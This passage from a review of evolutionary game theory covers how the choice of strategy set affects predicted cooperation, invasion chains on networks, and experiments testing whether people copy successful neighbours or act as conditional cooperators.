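A strategy's share also depends on which other strategies are in the set. Two of the three strategies in the tit-for-tat example cooperate when everyone uses them, so by chance alone (β = 0) the population would be cooperative 67% of the time. At β = 0.1, selection lowers this to 62%, even though tit-for-tat ranks first.

In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) compared this set of three with the full set of eight, using a population of 20 and β = 1. The smaller set modestly overstated cooperation. They recommend including every strategy that uses the same information, even those that seem pointless, because a strategy that is never common can still help another to invade.

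Their punishment example shows a much larger effect. Players can contribute to a public good, take advantage of it without contributing, or stay out for a fixed payoff. With four strategies, only contributors can punish, they can punish only non-contributors, and the chain predicts a high level of cooperation. With nine strategies, everyone who takes part can punish contributors, non-contributors or both, and the prediction hardly changes under strong selection. With 24 strategies, players who stay out can also punish and be punished, and cooperation collapses.

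The number of strategies matters less here than the assumption about whether people who stay out can punish. If the public good is a group hunt, someone who stayed at home may not know who contributed, so a model could reasonably leave out punishment by people who stay out. García and Traulsen argue that researchers should settle such questions by describing the situation in detail, not by choosing strategies that look interesting.

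They give a similar example for indirect reciprocity. If everyone judges others by the same cooperative norm and chooses only how to treat people judged good or bad, there are four strategies and cooperation is common. If people can also choose among 16 norms, there are 64 strategies and cooperation collapses. People who behave alike but judge by different norms earn the same payoff, so the norms change by neutral drift until defectors can invade.

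### Rankings on networks

Most invasion chains use fixation probabilities for a well-mixed population. Fudenberg and Imhof's general theorem also covers networks, provided that each fixation probability is averaged over the positions where newcomers appear. For example, on the ring of six under death-birth updating, the fixation probabilities calculated earlier for β = 0.5 imply that cooperation prevails about 62% of the time when b = 5 and c = 1.

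Exact chances of invasion are hard to calculate for many strategies on a large network, so researchers often simulate the process. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, compared an invasion chain for a well-mixed population with simulations on grids and scale-free networks. They used the Fermi function with β = 1 and six strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

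One strategy always cooperates and another always defects, and neither feels guilt. The other four start by defecting and can feel guilty about it, which lowers their payoff. Two of these then switch to cooperation. Guilt is "social" if a player feels it only when the partner feels guilty too, and finding this out also lowers the player's payoff. Players with non-social guilt avoid this loss, but defectors who feel no guilt can exploit them.

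On both kinds of network, guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of costs than in the well-mixed population, and cooperation was more common. Non-social guilt could also persist, because clustering protected those who felt it from exploiters. The strategies that rank highest in a well-mixed population may therefore not do best when people interact only with their neighbours.

### When a population needs several strategies

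Sometimes no single strategy works well if everyone uses it. In *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) studied populations that have to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Each individual sees only one of the factors that determine the outcome, and its strategy specifies which factor and how to turn it into an opinion. Individuals vote in groups, and the majority verdict among the groups becomes the population's prediction.

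Individuals copy members of their own group according to the Fermi function, with a selection strength of 1,000. With probability 0.02, an individual tries a random new strategy instead. In a population of about 10,000, this means around 200 new strategies per generation, far too many for an invasion chain.

If individuals earn more for being right themselves, they all end up watching the most informative factor, and the population loses the diversity it needs. Wang and colleagues instead reward an individual only when its opinion could change its group's verdict, so an opinion earns a payoff if it would help correct a wrong collective prediction. With 101 groups, populations reached 92–97% accuracy on four test problems with two factors. Without separate groups, populations did no better than chance on problems in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

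These results come from proofs and simulations, not observations of people, but they identify a kind of problem for which an invasion chain is unsuitable. The chain would compare populations in which everyone watches the same factor in the same way, and no such population could solve a problem that requires watching two factors.

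## Experiments on how people copy in networks

The models in the previous sections show what follows from an assumed copying rule. To find out whether people use such rules, researchers have had participants play for real money in place of the simulated individuals.

### Fitting a copying function to human choices

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recruited 400 students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a four-by-four grid with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a player either cooperated with all four neighbours or defected against all four. A pair of cooperators earned 0.30 euros each and a pair of defectors 0.10 each. In a mixed pair, the defector earned 0.40 and the cooperator nothing. This is a donation game with b = 0.30 and c =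 0.10, plus a fixed 0.10 per game. After every round, players saw their neighbours' moves and total payoffs next to their own.

In 15 of the groups, neighbours stayed the same throughout. In the other 10, everyone moved to a new random position after each round, which made lasting clusters impossible. Cooperation started at about 70% in both versions and then declined, with no significant difference between them.

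Traulsen and colleagues could not directly fit pairwise comparison with a random role model, because the data do not show which neighbour a player had in mind when it switched. They instead compared each player with the highest-earning neighbour who had made the opposite move. The probability of switching rose with that neighbour's advantage, and the best-fitting Fermi function had β = 1.20 ± 0.25. The paper gives no unit for β. If it is per euro, a player would copy a neighbour who earned 0.50 euros more with probability 0.65. Cooperating with four neighbours cost 0.40 euros, so under the same assumption the product of β, this cost and the 16 players is 7.7, far too large for the first-order formulas to give reliable probabilities.

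Traulsen and colleagues also fitted separate curves to cooperators and defectors. The curves imply that at equal payoffs a cooperator would switch 53% of the time and a defector 31%, whereas the ordinary Fermi function gives 50% for both. In Wang's model of unequal reluctance to switch, cooperation gains when cooperators are more reluctant than defectors, but among these students the defectors were more reluctant.

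Players often made moves that none of their neighbours had made. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, though there were only 45 such cases. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time, in 1,400 cases. Under pairwise comparison both figures would be zero. At a rate of 25%, a group of 16 defectors would produce about four new cooperators every round, so neither strategy could take over for long. Fixation probabilities and invasion chains do not describe such a group, because they apply when newcomers are rare.

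The figure that Zheng and colleagues cite, that imitation accounts for 62% of choices, also comes from this experiment. It applies only to the start of the game, when 62% of choices matched the most successful strategy in the player's neighbourhood. The fitted trend rises to about 85% by the last round. But players who matched that strategy were not necessarily copying it. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data and found that defection was almost always the most successful strategy nearby, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be imitating. To measure how many matches would occur by chance, they kept each player's sequence of moves but reassigned the players to random positions 10,000 times. The real data contained slightly more matches than the reshuffled data. The difference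 was statistically significant, but most of the 62% could still be coincidence.

### Larger networks in Madrid and Zaragoza

A grid of 16 players may be too small for clusters of cooperators to form. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13-by-13 grid where everyone had eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with new neighbours each round, then 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

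Cooperation began above 50% in the first part and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20% in the second part. In the third, it restarted at 32% but fell again, so fixed neighbours raised cooperation only temporarily. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the same grid with everyone copying the best-earning neighbour, cooperation always ended at either zero or close to 100%.

Two years later, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs with 1,229 pupils from 42 secondary schools across Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 pupils on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, falling quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly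 to about 30% over 51 rounds. Well-connected players did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

This result may be compatible with the simulations in which scale-free networks strongly favour cooperation, because those mostly used accumulated payoffs. Participants in Zaragoza saw each neighbour's payoff per contact. When players compare payoffs this way, scale-free networks give cooperation little or no advantage, even if everyone copies successful neighbours. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an uneven network alone does not raise cooperation among people, but it did not test whether they would copy a hub if they could see its very large total payoff.

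### Responding to moves or to payoffs

In the Madrid experiment, players' next moves depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on their own last move. In the third part, players who had just cooperated were more than 50% likely to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely the more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this "moody conditional cooperation".

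Not everyone behaved this way. In the third part, 91 of the 169 players were conditional cooperators, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated. Someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be a habitual cooperator, so last moves would predict next moves even if no individual's mood ever changed. But the pattern remained among the conditional cooperators alone, so habitual cooperators and defectors cannot explain all of it.

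The Zaragoza data showed the same pattern on both networks. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no relationship between a player's next move and the largest payoff difference the player could see between neighbouring cooperators and defectors. In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) examined the grid data from Germany, Madrid and Zaragoza together. They found moody conditional cooperation in all three and no significant evidence for either pairwise comparison or copying the best neighbour.

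The German data yielded a clear β in 2010 but no significant evidence for pairwise comparison in 2014, probably because payoffs and moves are closely linked. Each additional cooperating neighbour raised a player's own payoff by 0.30 euros, which reduced the advantage of any neighbour who was doing better. A cooperator who ignored payoffs but stopped cooperating when few neighbours cooperated would therefore seem to switch more often as the payoff gap widened. This means conditional cooperation can also produce the positive β that pairwise comparison predicts.

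Learning from one's own rewards is even harder to distinguish from conditional cooperation. Suppose players repeat moves that have just earned them a lot. Players with many cooperating neighbours earn well, so cooperators among them keep cooperating and defectors keep defecting. This is the moody pattern, including the odd behaviour of the defectors. On a grid, a player's last move and the number of cooperating neighbours determine the player's payoff exactly, so no analysis of the last round alone can separate the two explanations. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) argues for learning. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Zaragoza data with a model in which players weigh their own gain against a social norm.

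The two experiments gave different results when players' neighbours changed. In Madrid, once neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated no longer responded to cooperation with more cooperation. Grujić and colleagues concluded that players had been reciprocating with particular neighbours. In Germany, the moody pattern was much the same whether neighbours stayed or changed, and players in the changing groups could not see how their new neighbours had behaved before. Reciprocity between particular neighbours cannot explain the German result, but a general expectation about others or learning from one's own rewards could. The German comparison is cleaner because it used separate groups, whereas the students in Madrid had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours.

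All this evidence comes from players whose neighbours were also responding to them. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) added artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. Their online game had 24 players on one of five networks, ranging from separate, fully connected groups to a random regular network. The network had no significant effect on average contributions. People generally behaved like conditional cooperators towards the artificial players. Because the researchers controlled those players, the experiment can show that neighbours' contributions cause a change in behaviour. Participants did not see their neighbours' payoffs, so they could not have been copying the highest earner. But a generous neighbour also raises a player's own payoff, so participants may still have been learning from their own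 rewards.

If people respond mainly to what their neighbours do, success does not attract imitators, so cooperators gain little from it. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and predicted that cooperation would be the same on very different networks. The Zaragoza experiment confirmed this prediction, but it also showed a slow decline in cooperation that the model did not include.

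The absence of a network effect does not prove that people ignore payoffs, because payoff-based copying could also fail to produce one if people copy as noisily as the German students seemed to. In their 2012 reanalysis, Grujić and colleagues simulated a grid and a population with changing neighbours, using rules fitted to the data. Copying the best neighbour led to more cooperation on the grid than in the population with changing neighbours only if players never explored. When players explored at the observed rate, the difference disappeared. The fitted Fermi rule and the moody rule gave no difference either.

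### Stable cooperation on a ring

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used payoffs too low for a network to support cooperation. They tested whether cooperation would last when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeded the number of neighbours, k. In theory, death-birth updating on a large regular network favours cooperation under this condition. The network was a ring in which each player had one, two or three neighbours on each side. Cooperating cost a player 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. As in the grid experiments, players saw their neighbours' moves and payoffs.

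In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed but declined when positions changed every round. The difference was statistically significant in the second half of the game (p = 0.039).

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds, in groups of about 24. Each player had k = 2, 4 or 6 fixed neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating, b/c, was 2, 4 or 6, which gave nine versions. In the three versions where b/c was greater than k, cooperation levelled off in the second half, cooperators clustered together, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. In the other six, cooperation kept falling. Versions with b/c equal to k ended with significantly less cooperation than those with b/c above k, and did not differ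 significantly from those with b/c below k. Rand and colleagues also ran the three versions with b/c above k with changing neighbours, and cooperation declined.

These results do not support pairwise comparison, which works against cooperation on a ring with k = 2 at any selection strength. Death-birth updating predicts the threshold, but so does a simple form of conditional cooperation. When b/c is greater than k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. People who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would therefore show the same threshold, as Rand and colleagues acknowledge.

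Varying group size could distinguish between these two explanations. With four neighbours and b/c = 5, the exact death-birth condition holds only in groups of more than 32, but the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating in a group of any size.

Comparing fixed neighbours with changing ones cannot separate the effects of clustering and reciprocity, because changing neighbours prevents clusters from lasting and stops players from rewarding or punishing the same people over time. Rand and colleagues reply that repeated play alone did not sustain cooperation in earlier experiments with fixed neighbours. But most of those experiments had a lower benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) relative to the number of neighbours (k), which also makes reciprocity less rewarding.

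Cooperators explored less when cooperation paid better. Those whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was at most k, but only 5.1% of the time when it was higher. A rule based only on the share of cooperating neighbours cannot explain this difference, because that share was the same in both cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 15.7% and 17.4% of the time, respectively. If players switched at these rates whatever their neighbours did, cooperation would settle at 53% when b/c was at most k and 77% when it was higher. Some of the stability of cooperation may therefore come from a reluctance to stop cooperating rather than from copying.

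### Payoffs, information and length of play

The table compares the main experiments. Its fourth column gives the exact b/c needed under death-birth updating for a regular network of the same size as the experiment's. The payoffs in the Madrid and Zaragoza experiments do not form a donation game, so the table uses the equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues calculate.

| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | b/c needed | Rounds with fixed neighbours | Cooperation |
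|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, Germany | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | 25 | Declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 47 and 58 | Declined to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, Zaragoza grid | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 51 | Declined to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | 50 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | 15 | Levelled off |
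| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 15 | Levelled off |

Payoffs explain most of the difference. In the German and Madrid experiments, b/c was well below the threshold, so the theory did not predict lasting cooperation. Zaragoza is the exception, because b/c was clearly above the threshold and cooperation still fell. Rand and colleagues object that the Zaragoza study had only one network of each kind, and suggest that teenagers may have experimented more than older players. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because cooperation declined in much the same way on both networks, each with more than 600 players. The second is a guess, although the exploration rate in the Zaragoza data could be used to test it. The Zaragoza result makes it doubtful that b/c > k is enough to sustain cooperation outside small rings.

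All of these experiments showed players their neighbours' payoffs, so the information shown cannot explain why the experiments differ. It may matter in other experiments. Rand and colleagues point out that players in several earlier studies, including that of Suri and Watts, could not have copied their most successful neighbours because they did not see what their neighbours earned. In a 2007 experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, cooperation was not stable even though b/c was 5 and some networks had k = 4. The players had to work out the game's payoffs from the results, which probably led them to experiment a lot.

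The number of rounds matters mainly for the online results. In Madrid, cooperation took about 25 rounds to settle, so a 15-round game could end before a slow decline became visible. The Yale experiment lasted long enough to rule this out, but only for k = 2 and b/c = 6. The evidence that cooperation is stable with four neighbours comes only from short games.

### Separating copying from other kinds of learning

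Recent models increasingly combine copying with other ways of learning. In *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025), players either learn by trial and error which strategy works or imitate successful neighbours. The two processes can reinforce each other. When neighbours imitate a cooperator, the cooperator's payoff rises, so even players who learn only from experience have a reason to cooperate.

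*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) studies people who play two games at once, sometimes with a different partner in each. It models learning as introspection, in which players revise their strategies by considering their own payoffs. The paper argues that pairwise imitation is less plausible in this setting because a strategy that works well against one person's partners may do badly against another's. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies repeated public goods games. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what players are trying to achieve from their choices, instead of starting from a learning rule.

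Matching the overall level of cooperation is weak evidence that a model describes how people decide. Traulsen and colleagues could match the decline in their experiment with a rule that mixed random choices with copying the best neighbour, even though the later reanalysis found little sign of such copying. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need to vary payoffs independently of moves, for example by giving random bonuses that everyone can see. A bonus to a neighbour should make that neighbour's strategy more attractive to players who copy successful people, but should not affect players who learn only from their own rewards. A bonus to the player should make both types more likely to repeat their last move. Conditional cooperators who respond only to their neighbours' moves should ignore both bonuses.
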